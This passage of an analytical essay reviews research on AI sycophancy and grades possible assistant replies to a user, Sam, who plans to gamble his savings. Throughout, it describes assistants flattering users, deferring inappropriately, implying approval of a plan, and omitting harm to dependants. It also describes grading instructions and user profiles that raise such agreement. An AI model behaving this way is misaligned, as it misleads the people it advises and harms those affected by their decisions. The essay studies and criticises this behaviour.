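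Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, a program that learns to predict which replies people will prefer, favours replies that take over a person's judgment. Companies use these models' scores to train assistants. The researchers wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best from increasingly large batches. The share of picked replies that took over barely changed as the batches grew, whereas it should have risen if the model favoured them. This preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither made the problem much worse nor corrected it.

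When one model grades another's replies, its written instructions on what to reward can also encourage agreement with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write such instructions for 20 appealing values, including empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for "user-centricity" rewarded replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". Those for "social harmony" favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

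The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set of instructions and on a set that favoured the opposite value. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in models trained on the original instructions and 36.9% in those trained on the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original instructions in all 20 pairs. This three-point effect is small, especially since the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it, and 20 values picked at random gave mixed results. But the wording about the user's authority is very close to what supporters of the coherence-only view want from an assistant. Someone could write such wording because they respect people's right to choose, and a grading model could apply it by rewarding replies that agree with users.

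A friendly manner may have a similar effect. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher asked models the same questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X". They counted the extra errors models made when the user stated a wrong answer, and compared the original models with versions trained to be warmer. This separates deference from ignorance, because a model that can't answer a question will get it wrong both times. Their finding that warmth can increase sycophancy supports Anthropic's suspicion that empathy makes it harder for Claude to hold a position, although their questions, unlike Sam's, had correct answers.

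Besides training, information about the user can cause inappropriate agreement. Many assistants now receive a profile of the user or a record of earlier chats along with each question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a one-paragraph profile that matched the supposed writer of each message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. When the researchers put a long run of unrelated science and mathematics between the matching profile and the question, the increase over having no profile shrank to 2.4 points.

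That is awkward for people who want assistants to judge ends, because knowing more about Sam would give an assistant a better claim to argue with him but may also make it more likely to agree. The invented profiles were probably clearer and more relevant to the questions than a real assistant's memory would be, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

### How the studies would grade "consistent with your values"

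Suppose the assistant tells Sam only that his choice is consistent with his values. Most of these measures would have trouble with that reply.

Cheng and colleagues' main results would probably not count a reply that defends a choice by appealing to the user's values. GPT-4o would be likely to label such a reply as neutral or as implicit endorsement, and the calculation includes only explicit endorsement and explicit disapproval. The researchers limited it this way partly because people couldn't reliably tell the finer categories apart. Two trained annotators agreed on 84% of replies when they only had to separate explicit endorsement from explicit disapproval, but on just 49% when they used all four labels. In studying how AI advice affects people, Cheng and colleagues also found that readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. When they included implicit endorsements, the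 models' endorsement rate was still well above people's, but that broader count doesn't separate appeals to the user's values from other endorsements.

One of Cheng and colleagues' examples of sycophancy is close to the reply Sam might get. A user wrote that since they didn't have to do anything, they wouldn't. GPT-5 called this "a powerful realization", told the user they were right, and asked what they wanted and which trade-offs they could accept. Without the opening praise, the reply would be a question about the user's priorities, and the study's method might well have set it aside as neutral.

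Sharma and colleagues' grader would probably rate the reply to Sam favourably, because it counts helping users clarify their own values as good behaviour. When a user asks for a value judgment, it classes a direct answer as disempowering and accepts turning the user back to their own values instead. Anthropic's sycophancy classifier measures frankness and willingness to push back. If the assistant told Sam plainly that he was overrating wealth, it might do well on the sycophancy measure and badly on the disempowerment one. Both measures come from work at Anthropic, and a company that relied on only one could push its assistant towards the fault that the other measures.

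The most suitable category is "unwarranted deference", from Bhattacharjee and colleagues' list of ways to be sycophantic. It describes a model that avoids taking a position by leaving the matter to the user when it should engage critically. But their grader needs a reference answer to decide when agreement is inappropriate, and they say the grader doesn't cover questions of advice, taste or values. Assistants are most likely to tell users that a choice fits their values when answering those questions.

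No known study counts this reply separately, so there is no good estimate of how often assistants give it or whether newer models give it more often. Researchers could test for it by writing pairs of fictional users whose plans are equally coherent but whose ends are very different. One might want to spend his savings on a year with his dying father, and the other on impressing strangers online. If an assistant told both only that their choice was consistent with their values, it would be judging only coherence, whatever its developer had written about caring for users' long-term good.

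## What agreeing and challenging advice does to people

Assistants often side with users, but that does little harm if users ignore them. Sam might ignore an assistant that praises his plan, or become more committed to the plan when an assistant criticises it. Several teams have tested how AI advice affects people, though mostly in experiments about quarrels, small payments and political opinions rather than life savings.

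### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues, who compared models' endorsements with those of human advisers, also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had said the writer was not at fault. Participants read a reply that either defended their conduct or said they were in the wrong. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they thought they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

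In the third experiment in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, 800 people each discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The quarrel had to closely resemble a situation on a short list, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

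| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect of agreement on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with replies in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Participant's own quarrel, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

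The messages people wrote in the imagined quarrels showed the same pattern. About 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to these judgments, although people trusted the reply more when they thought a human had written it.

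People also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted the chatbot more after reading them, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Some called the agreeable chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint such comments were about as common for it as for the other chatbot. So people didn't seem to notice when they were getting automatic approval.

These experiments compared an adviser that always approves with one that always disapproves, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. The table would look much the same if agreement had left people's opinions unchanged and criticism had shaken them. The experiments therefore can't show whether people would have been better off without the agreeable chatbot.

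More apologies may also not always be better. In the imagined quarrels, forum users had already judged the writer to be at fault. Nobody had judged who was at fault in the real quarrels, yet the critical chatbot told everyone that they had behaved badly, including people who may have done nothing wrong.

### Thirty other decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did include people who got no advice. They recruited about 1,500 people and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study. The decisions included dividing money with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings, and choosing between a savings account and a share fund. In a small-stakes version of Sam's decision, participants said how much guaranteed money they would accept in place of a ticket with a 50% chance of $3.

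Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They were then randomly assigned to go straight to the final choice, to have a short chat with an ordinary chatbot first, or to chat first with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic by Conlon and Schwardmann's measure. 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning, and it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised in all 30 tasks. Yet people who talked to it moved away from their leanings on average. Without a chat, the final choices of people leaning in opposite directions differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the choices were. The chat reduced that gap by about a fifth.

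Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict this result, and 82% wrongly expected the chat to push people further in the direction they were already leaning.

Sycophancy still affected participants, though. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations were supportive, and the gap between the two groups was about as wide as without a chat. The share of supporting arguments predicted the effect on choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it worst. So an assistant could probably be quite pleasant to Sam as long as it also mentioned the reasons to keep his money.

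Moving away from your first thought isn't always an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, a small gain. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, and for those, Conlon and Schwardmann rely on people's greater confidence that they had chosen what was best for them. This is weak evidence, because the more sycophantic chatbot raised confidence more than the ordinary one did, while apparently improving accuracy less.

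### Why the results differ

The two papers' results are more similar than their titles suggest, since in both a more agreeable chatbot left people closer to where they had started. But Cheng and colleagues compared agreement with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot.

The chatbots could also add different things in the two situations. Someone who has just read the rules of an unfamiliar game may not have thought of the obvious argument against their first choice, and even the sycophantic chatbot often supplied it. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account. The most useful thing it could add is how the other person might see the matter, but Cheng and colleagues found that the agreeable replies were less likely to mention this.

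People may also find it harder to admit that they treated a friend badly than to change their minds in one of the 30 tasks, where participants had formed their leanings a minute or so earlier and had little reason to defend them. Conlon and Schwardmann expect that sycophancy could do more damage where someone's identity or ego is at stake.

The two teams also measured different outcomes. One asked people how right they felt and what they intended to do, while the other mostly recorded choices with money at stake. Feelings and intentions may not predict behaviour, since a person can feel vindicated by a chatbot and still apologise the next day.

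Another experiment suggests that the measured effect of an agreeable chatbot depends a good deal on what it is compared with. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either an agreeable chatbot or a neutral one, which gave several perspectives without taking a side. After one conversation, the agreeable chatbot didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, but this result makes it more likely that criticism produced a good part of the difference in their experiments.

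Sam's conversation has elements of both. At first, he resembles a participant in the 30 tasks. He may not have worked out the average payout or thought about roulette, and an assistant can help by mentioning them, even if it is too friendly. Once he has heard this and still wants to invest, the assistant has no neglected facts left to offer. If people in the 30 tasks were moved by considerations they had neglected, an agreeable reply at that stage would contain nothing to offset the agreement.

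### Three weeks of advice

Most of these experiments lasted a single conversation or an hour. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot. The challenging one questioned people's views and offered counterarguments.

By the end, people with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They spent no less time with other people, but their view of those people relative to the chatbot seems to have changed, since the drop in satisfaction was linked to feeling that the chatbot understood them almost as well as other people did.

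A shorter experiment with 592 people suggests how this could happen. After one conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected it to take more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about it enough. If Sam's assistant leaves him feeling that the matter is settled, he may never mention the venture to his sister, who would have argued with him.

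These effects are small. The difference in social satisfaction was a fifth of a standard deviation, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered it as an exploratory measure. Agreement didn't make people more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than neutral advice did. But people who felt better understood also reported stronger intentions to act on the chatbot's advice, so an assistant that makes Sam feel understood may have more influence over him, whether or not its advice is good.

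### Do people want to be challenged?

Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who preferred the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice.

Hall and Hart found a similar split between liking and learning in an experiment that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the research, 438 people each picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. People who talked to the chatbot that validated their thinking enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and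 explained their thinking in more depth. The third chatbot, a popular model with no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one.

Hall and Hart treat the longer replies as a sign that people were thinking harder. That may be right, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. People can also feel they have learned something when they haven't, and the results don't show whether anyone's relationship improved.

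Challenge seems to affect confidence more easily than opinions. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss three policies, including a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to hold its position unless the user gave it a good reason not to. People who talked to it changed their opinions about as often as everyone else, but were more likely to become less confident than people who used the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on opinions.

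Losing confidence could be what Sam needs, or it could make him miserable about a decision he goes through with anyway. It depends on whether he was overconfident before, which nobody can tell from the drop in confidence alone.

People seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Naveed and Fain found no sign that people preferred either of their deliberately sycophantic versions to the ordinary model. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most people like, which would give companies little reason to make them either more or less agreeable.

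### Following advice and handing over decisions

People often follow assistants' advice, or at least say they do. In an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, people talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes about matters such as health, careers and relationships (Luettgau et al., 2025, cited in *Tailored to you*, 2026). About three-quarters of those who got advice later said they had followed it. Weeks afterwards, their well-being was no better than that of people who had just had a casual conversation with the chatbot.

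The three-quarters figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, because it would include people who were already going to do what the chatbot advised. The finding on well-being is more informative, because the researchers compared randomly formed groups.

The quality of the reasons also affects whether people take advice. *Tailored to you* mentions a 2026 experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people with or without an argument. Perhaps people give an assistant the benefit of the doubt when it offers no reason, but not when its reason is plainly poor.

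The pension experiment in *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) is the one most similar to Sam's savings case. 400 employees in South Korea each chose a portfolio and then received either an aggressive or a cautious recommendation from an AI model. Those who revised their portfolios typically made about half of the recommended change and also made other changes of their own. The advice changed how much risk they took, even where it didn't help them get more return for that risk.

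How much risk to accept depends largely on what people want, so the advice had affected something close to their ends, though no one had criticised those ends. Two leading models also made substantially different recommendations when given identical information. Someone in Sam's position could end up with a riskier pension because he used one assistant rather than another.

Advice doesn't always change what people decide. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or getting no advice. The chatbots gave more facts than the human advisers and more often stated an opinion and justified it. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing, but also more sycophantic, and donations didn't differ between the groups. In the quarrel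 experiments, people trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but those replies had the same wording under both labels, whereas Maier and colleagues used real human advisers, who put in less effort than the chatbots.

People can also come to rely on an assistant to make judgments for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues distinguish asking a model to decide ("Should I quit my job?") from asking it to help with deciding (for example, by suggesting a good way to think about quitting). They apply the same distinction to understanding other people, making moral judgments and writing personal messages. In public records of about 68,000 prompts, requests for the model to make the judgment became more common between 2023 and 2026, and younger people made more of them.

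An assistant's behaviour seems to be part of the reason people hand over their judgments to it. Cheng and colleagues analysed 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a longer study of sycophantic AI, and found that models which took a side led people to hand over more of their judgments. This is a problem for anyone who wants assistants to judge ends. An assistant that keeps telling people what it thinks of their goals may teach them to ask for its opinion instead of forming their own. But these models had instructions to take a side throughout, and an assistant that gave an opinion once, when asked, might not have this effect.

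In a separate experiment with 520 people, those who saw AI as warmer and viewed it more favorably were more inclined to use it this way. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models should offer several interpretations and lay out competing considerations, which leaves the decision to users.

### Starting from a person's own values

Human counsellors have a long record of helping people change without telling them what to want. Motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, began as a way of helping people with drinking problems. The counsellor asks what matters to the client, draws out gaps between that and what the client does, and lets the client voice the reasons for changing instead of arguing for them. A father who says his children come first might notice for himself that spending most evenings drunk conflicts with that.

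*A Meta-Analysis of Motivational Interviewing* (Lundahl et al., 2010) combined the results of 119 studies on drinking, smoking, drug use, diet, exercise and similar problems. Compared with weak alternatives, such as a waiting list or a leaflet, motivational interviewing improved outcomes by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, so the typical client did better than about 61% of the people in the comparison groups. Compared with other specific treatments, its average advantage was 0.09 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

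So working from people's own values can change what they do, and it seems to do about as well as other established methods. But clients also get an hour with someone who listens to them and takes the problem seriously, so the meta-analysis doesn't show that the appeal to values causes the change.

The method also assumes a particular end. A clinic that offers it to heavy drinkers has already decided that they should drink less, and counsellors ask about the values most likely to support drinking less. Before using it with Sam, someone would have to decide whether the conversation should lead him towards the house or the venture.

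Other conversations help by changing what people believe. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026) tested a chatbot that helps people reinterpret a breakup, and reported a lasting fall in distress after a single session. Someone who stops believing that nobody will ever love them again may feel much better, but presumably still wants to be loved.

### The missing experiment on ends

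The critical chatbots in these experiments questioned people's conduct, opinions or reasoning. None of the experiments tested what happens when an assistant tells people that what they want isn't worth wanting. A few of the chatbots may have questioned someone's ends, but no one separated those cases from the rest or found out how those people fared.

To do that, researchers could recruit people with coherent plans like Sam's and give them all the same facts. The assistant would also tell a randomly chosen half that their goal isn't worth what they are giving up for it. The researchers could follow both groups for a few years and count how many people in each changed course.

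Deciding which group was better off would be harder. If the researchers asked people how satisfied they were, those who had learned to expect little would score well. If they measured savings, health and friendships, they would be assuming that these are worth having, which is the kind of judgment the experiment is supposed to test. They could ask participants at the start what would count as a good result and judge the outcome by that, but anyone whose ends the assistant had changed would give a different answer by the end.

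## When "consistent with your values" is a failure of alignment

Whether an assistant fails Sam by telling him his choice is "consistent with your values" depends partly on what the assistant is supposed to be aligned with. Studies of sycophancy can't settle what that should be, because researchers have to decide what counts as a good reply before they can measure sycophancy.

### Aligned with what?

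Whether the reply is aligned depends on which of Gabriel's six alignment targets we use. If Sam asked the assistant to check his plan for conflicts, the reply follows his instructions and serves his expressed intentions. It is a doubtful match for his revealed preferences, since he spent years saving for a house and has done nothing so far to get rich. It matches his informed preferences only if he would still want to invest after learning and thinking more, which nobody has checked. It doesn't address his well-being or whether investing would be morally right.

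According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), people writing about AI often confuse these targets. The paper also matches some of them to training methods. Inferring people's goals from their behaviour targets revealed preferences, while trying to correct for their cognitive biases arguably targets informed preferences. A developer could therefore choose a target without noticing, by choosing a method.

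Gabriel finds problems with each alignment target taken alone. People can intend things because they are misinformed, and they can prefer things that harm them or restrict others. Better information doesn't remove every harmful preference. Gabriel thinks well-being avoids some of these problems, since people disagree less about what makes a life go well than about which ends are rational. Most accounts of well-being include health, security, shelter, relationships and autonomy. But these goods conflict in Sam's case, because an assistant aligned with his well-being would have reason both to protect his savings and to let him run his own life.

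In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) consider the developer and society as well as the user and the assistant. On their account, an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits the user when asked to and in the way the user expects. It is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, or harms someone without benefiting anybody.

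The reply to Sam could go wrong in several of these ways. If a company trained its assistant to give such replies because they please customers, the company would be favouring itself at Sam's expense. If Sam mistook the reply for a recommendation and lost everything, the reply might have harmed him without helping anyone. If other people depend on the money, the reply could favour him at their expense. An assistant can also make the opposite mistake and favour others at the user's expense, for example by refusing to discuss risky investments because society would be better off with more savers.

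Gabriel and colleagues decide what counts as "disproportionately" by appealing to principles that people with different moral views could endorse after a fair process. No such process has yet produced principles for advice about savings, so their list is more useful for noticing who might lose out than for proving that an assistant has done wrong.

People can also mean at least five things by "consistent with your values", and some of them are much harder to defend than others.

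### Reporting a fit the user asked about

Suppose a woman wants shorter hours, a job near her parents and at least her current salary, and asks an assistant whether a job offer fits those aims. It checks the details and says it does. On the coherence-only view, this is a success. People who want assistants to judge ends will usually agree, because nothing on her list looks mistaken. Supporters of reflective endorsement would object only if she seemed likely to change the list on reflection, perhaps because she wrote it an hour after an argument with her boss.

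Sam could ask a similar question, but after two messages his assistant doesn't know enough about him to speak of "your values". *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that work on alignment rarely addresses the difference between values and preferences explicitly. It also criticises a technique that treats all feedback alike, whether it expresses a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. If preferences rest on values and reasons, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold, Sam's wish to be rich is only evidence of what he values, and the assistant hasn't found out why he wants to be rich.

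"I see no conflict between this and what you've told me" would be more accurate. Supporters of the coherence-only view have good reason to insist on that wording, because Sam may hold other values that conflict with the plan.

### Inferring the values from the choice

An assistant can also start from the user's choice and then pick a value that fits it. When Sam says he will invest, the assistant tells him this is consistent with how much he values boldness, but if he had kept the money, it would have said the same about how much he values security. Sam learns nothing from passing this test because any choice would pass.

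Engineers face the same problem when they try to infer goals from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes what someone does and looks for a reward function, a way of scoring outcomes, that the behaviour would maximise. Gabriel notes that many different reward functions fit any observed behaviour, a problem Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy. If Sam invests his money, he might want to be rich, enjoy risk, or want to empty his bank account before his brother asks for a loan. Choosing between these explanations may require controversial assumptions about how rational Sam is.

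Even knowing what someone values may not settle much about which choice fits those values. Each dilemma in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) set two values against each other and came with replies arguing for both options from each value. Sam's love of freedom could likewise support investing, because rich people don't need a boss, or keeping his savings, because they would let him quit a job he hated. An assistant that starts from his choice can nearly always find a value to justify it.

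This is a failure on all three positions. Supporters of the coherence-only view have the most reason to complain, because the assistant appears to apply their test but relies on an attitude it invented. Without knowing Sam's values, the assistant also can't tell whether he would endorse the choice on reflection or whether his ends are worth having.

Sam's conversation is a borderline case. He stated his new aim, but only after hearing an objection to the old one, and "I want a chance to get rich" comes close to describing the investment again. The assistant could ask what else he would do to get rich. If he has no interest in a better-paid job or a second income, wealth may not be what attracts him to the venture.

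### Answering a different question

"Is this a good idea?" is a broader question than "Does this fit what I want?" Even on a Humean account, the answer to the first depends on the odds and the alternatives. If the assistant tells Sam that the plan fits his values before telling him about the 90% chance of losing everything, it fails on the coherence-only view too, because that view requires it to correct factual mistakes.

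The positions differ once Sam knows the facts. Supporters of the coherence-only view think the rest of the question is Sam's to answer. Those who want assistants to judge ends will say the assistant has replaced Sam's question with an easier one. Supporters of reflective endorsement also see a failure, because nobody has found out whether Sam would approve of the choice after more thought.

Telling Sam whether a choice fits his goals is especially unhelpful if he is undecided between wealth and the house, since either choice could be coherent. An assistant that won't judge his ends should say so, for example: "I can tell you whether this fits your goals, but not whether the goals are right for you."

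### Suggesting approval

A driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by says, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver will assume that the garage is open, or at least may be, although the passer-by hasn't said so. The philosopher Paul Grice used this example in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) to explain how people communicate more than they say.

Grice thought that people normally expect each other to cooperate in conversation by giving enough information but not too much, having evidence for what they say, and being relevant and clear. When a remark would otherwise fall short of these expectations, the listener works out what the speaker must be thinking. Grice called the result a conversational implicature. Suppose a driver needs petrol and a passer-by mentions a garage. The remark is relevant only if the driver might be able to buy petrol there. If the passer-by knew that the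 garage was shut, everything they said would be true, but the driver would still have a good reason to complain.

Sam can reason in a similar way:

1. He asked whether to invest, and the assistant replied that investing is consistent with his values.
2. He has no reason to think that the assistant isn't trying to help.
3. A helpful adviser who still saw a serious problem would mention it, as this one did a moment ago.
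4. The assistant has done nothing to stop him from drawing that conclusion.
5. So the assistant must now think that investing is fine.

The same words can also suggest disapproval. Grice imagines a teacher who writes a reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. Readers expect a reference to contain praise, so they will take such faint praise as criticism and conclude that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Likewise, a friend who says "Well, it's consistent with your values" may mean that there is nothing else to be said for the plan. But Sam has just seen the assistant drop an objection, so approval is the more natural reading. The earlier finding that people often took neutral AI replies as approval also supports this reading.

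Grice's theory is about what speakers mean, and whether a language model means anything is debatable. Sam will draw the inference either way, and the developer can foresee this. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies Grice's approach to conversational agents and argues that the standards for good communication depend partly on the aim of the discussion. When someone asks for advice, the aim is usually to decide what to do, so a remark about how well an option fits their values is likely to sound like a recommendation.

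If the assistant didn't mean to approve, the reply also fails on all three positions. On the coherence-only view, it has conveyed an opinion of Sam's end, which the assistant should have left him to judge. People who want the assistant to judge ends will object that it hasn't given him reasons he could examine. Supporters of reflective endorsement will worry that he will stop thinking. A simple check for honesty could miss the problem. Gabriel and colleagues describe an influential standard on which assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Honesty on this standard includes giving accurate information, and the reply may be accurate when taken word by word.

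A speaker can cancel an implicature by adding a clause such as "I do not mean to imply", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*. The assistant could say, "I'm not saying I'd recommend it." But people seldom deny approving of something unless they have doubts about it, so Sam may now hear a criticism. A general explanation, such as "I don't give opinions on anyone's goals", would be more neutral. Grice calls this opting out, which means making it plain that you won't contribute what the conversation requires.

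### Leaving out other people

Suppose a man wants to sell the car his wife drives to work and buy a motorbike. The plan fits everything he has told the assistant about himself, but a reply that considers only his values ignores the effect on her. Anderson and colleagues argue that current training makes such omissions likely, because it rewards satisfying the current user while effects on other people stay mostly invisible. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) argues that aligning AI with human intentions, or making it helpful, honest and harmless, gives it too little guidance when several parties are involved.

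People who want assistants to judge ends will say the reply fails because the motorbike isn't worth what his wife would lose. Supporters of reflective endorsement will say it fails only if he would care about her journey to work once he thought about it. Most husbands would, but if he wouldn't, these supporters have no objection, even though she still loses the car.

The plan also passes a strict test of coherence. But the main arguments for the coherence-only view, that people should find their own values and run their own lives, don't give the man authority over his wife's life. Supporters of this view can consistently say that the assistant should mention her interests without judging whether a motorbike is worth wanting. So they too can count the omission as a failure, though not as a mistake about coherence.

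### Four replies to Sam

Suppose Sam has heard the odds and the comparison with roulette, has given up the house, and asks whether he should go ahead. The table grades four possible replies.

| Reply to Sam | Judging only coherence | Judging ends | Reflective endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Great plan. You know what you want, and this is a smart way to get it." | Fails: it praises his end and misdescribes the odds | Fails: even if the end is good, the venture is a poor way to achieve it | Fails: it encourages him to stop thinking |
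| "You'd rather have a chance at wealth than a house, so this is consistent with your values." | Nearly passes: the fit is real, but he may hear approval | Fails: it doesn't answer his question | Fails: it relies on an aim he has barely considered |
| "Imagine that the venture has failed and your savings are gone. What would you think of this decision?" | Passes: it leaves the judgment to him | Partly passes: it is useful, but holds back the assistant's view | Passes: it helps him test the aim |
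| "This aim looks unwise to me, because you'd be giving up all your savings for a one-in-ten chance. But it's your decision." | Fails: it judges his end | Passes, if the reasons are good | Partly passes: it gives him something to consider, but he may simply defer |

The praise fails on every position, and we can see why without deciding whether wealth is worth wanting. The question about losing everything is the only reply that fails on none of them. It is still slightly slanted, because it asks Sam to imagine only the bad outcome. The assistant could also ask how he would feel if he kept his money and the venture succeeded.

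But suppose he answers, "I'd be glad I tried. What do you think?" Asking him another question would now be evasive. The assistant has to give its opinion, openly decline to, or say only that his choice is consistent with his values. The three positions differ on which is best.

The grades for the doubtful reply are less certain than they look. Some supporters of the coherence-only view object mainly that the developer has no standing to judge users' ends, and they could accept an opinion that Sam asked for. Others worry about one assistant influencing millions of people, and Sam's asking doesn't remove that worry. Someone who wants the assistant to judge ends might also disagree with this judgment, because they might think a large gamble is reasonable if Sam is 25 and has a secure job.

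The wording could also be better. Wanting to be rich may not be unwise, and the reason given is about the price. "I think you'd be paying too much for this chance" would be clearer and easier for Sam to dispute.

### When the money also pays for his child's care

Now suppose Sam mentions that the $40,000 also pays for a carer for his disabled son. The same four replies get different grades.

| Reply to Sam | Judging only coherence | Judging ends | Reflective endorsement |
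|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for the plan | Fails | Fails badly | Fails |
| "Consistent with your values" | Fails if he means to keep paying for the care | Fails badly: it ignores his son | Fails: he has probably not thought this through |
| Question about losing everything | Partly passes: it may bring out the conflict | Fails: it asks only what Sam would think | Passes if the question makes him think of his son |
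| Doubt about the aim | Partly passes: there is now a good reason to object, but it doesn't give it | Partly passes: its advice is right, but it leaves out the main reason | Partly passes: it leaves out what he most needs to consider |

If Sam intends to keep paying the carer out of this money, his plans conflict, because investing it leaves a 90% chance that he won't be able to. Investing is therefore probably not consistent with his values. He could remove the conflict as he did with the house, by saying he no longer minds whether his son has a carer. His attitudes would then be coherent again, but his son would be no better off.

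None of the four replies mentions Sam's son, who may have more to lose than Sam does. Even the doubtful one objects only on Sam's behalf. A better reply would be: "If this money goes, who will pay for your son's care? I wouldn't invest any of it until you have an answer." Supporters of all three positions could accept this reply, because it points out a likely conflict, gives Sam something to reflect on and treats the care as worth protecting. If Sam said he didn't care, people who want assistants to judge ends could still object. Supporters of the coherence-only view would have to appeal to the limit on a person's authority over others. Those who rely on reflective endorsement could only hope that he would think again.

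Leaving the decision entirely to Sam is also harder to justify because his son has no say in it. Gabriel and colleagues write that assistants should be "loyal but not too loyal" to their users. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating an assistant as a fiduciary, a role like a lawyer's, with a duty to serve the client's best interests. The assistant would be an adviser rather than a moral authority. It could refuse to carry out highly unethical acts but still provide information that might harm the user, for instance about vaping. Under this model, Sam's assistant could answer his questions about the venture but perhaps decline to transfer the money. Declining wouldn't be paternalistic towards Sam if the assistant did so for his son's sake.

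In the original conversation, the assistant didn't know whether Sam had a child. It could have asked "Does anyone else depend on this money?" before telling him that his plan fit his values. That question is easy to justify under any of the three positions.

### What the grades still depend on

The answer depends first on whether ends can be mistaken. Gabriel mentions someone who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of his relationships and health. Humeans deny that such a goal can be mistaken in itself, and even the philosophers who think it can be disagree about which ends rationality requires.

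Fewer of the grades than one might expect depend on whether ends can be mistaken. Even if they can't, it is still wrong to call the venture a smart way to get rich, to invent values that match a choice, or to forget Sam's son. The doubtful reply would change the most, because the assistant could no longer claim that Sam was wrong about what is worth wanting. It could still say that it would choose differently, or appeal to other things he cares about. Gabriel's alternative, focusing on well-being, helps with the man who counts grass because his health and relationships are suffering. It helps much less with Sam's original choice, since both wealth and a house can be part of a good life.

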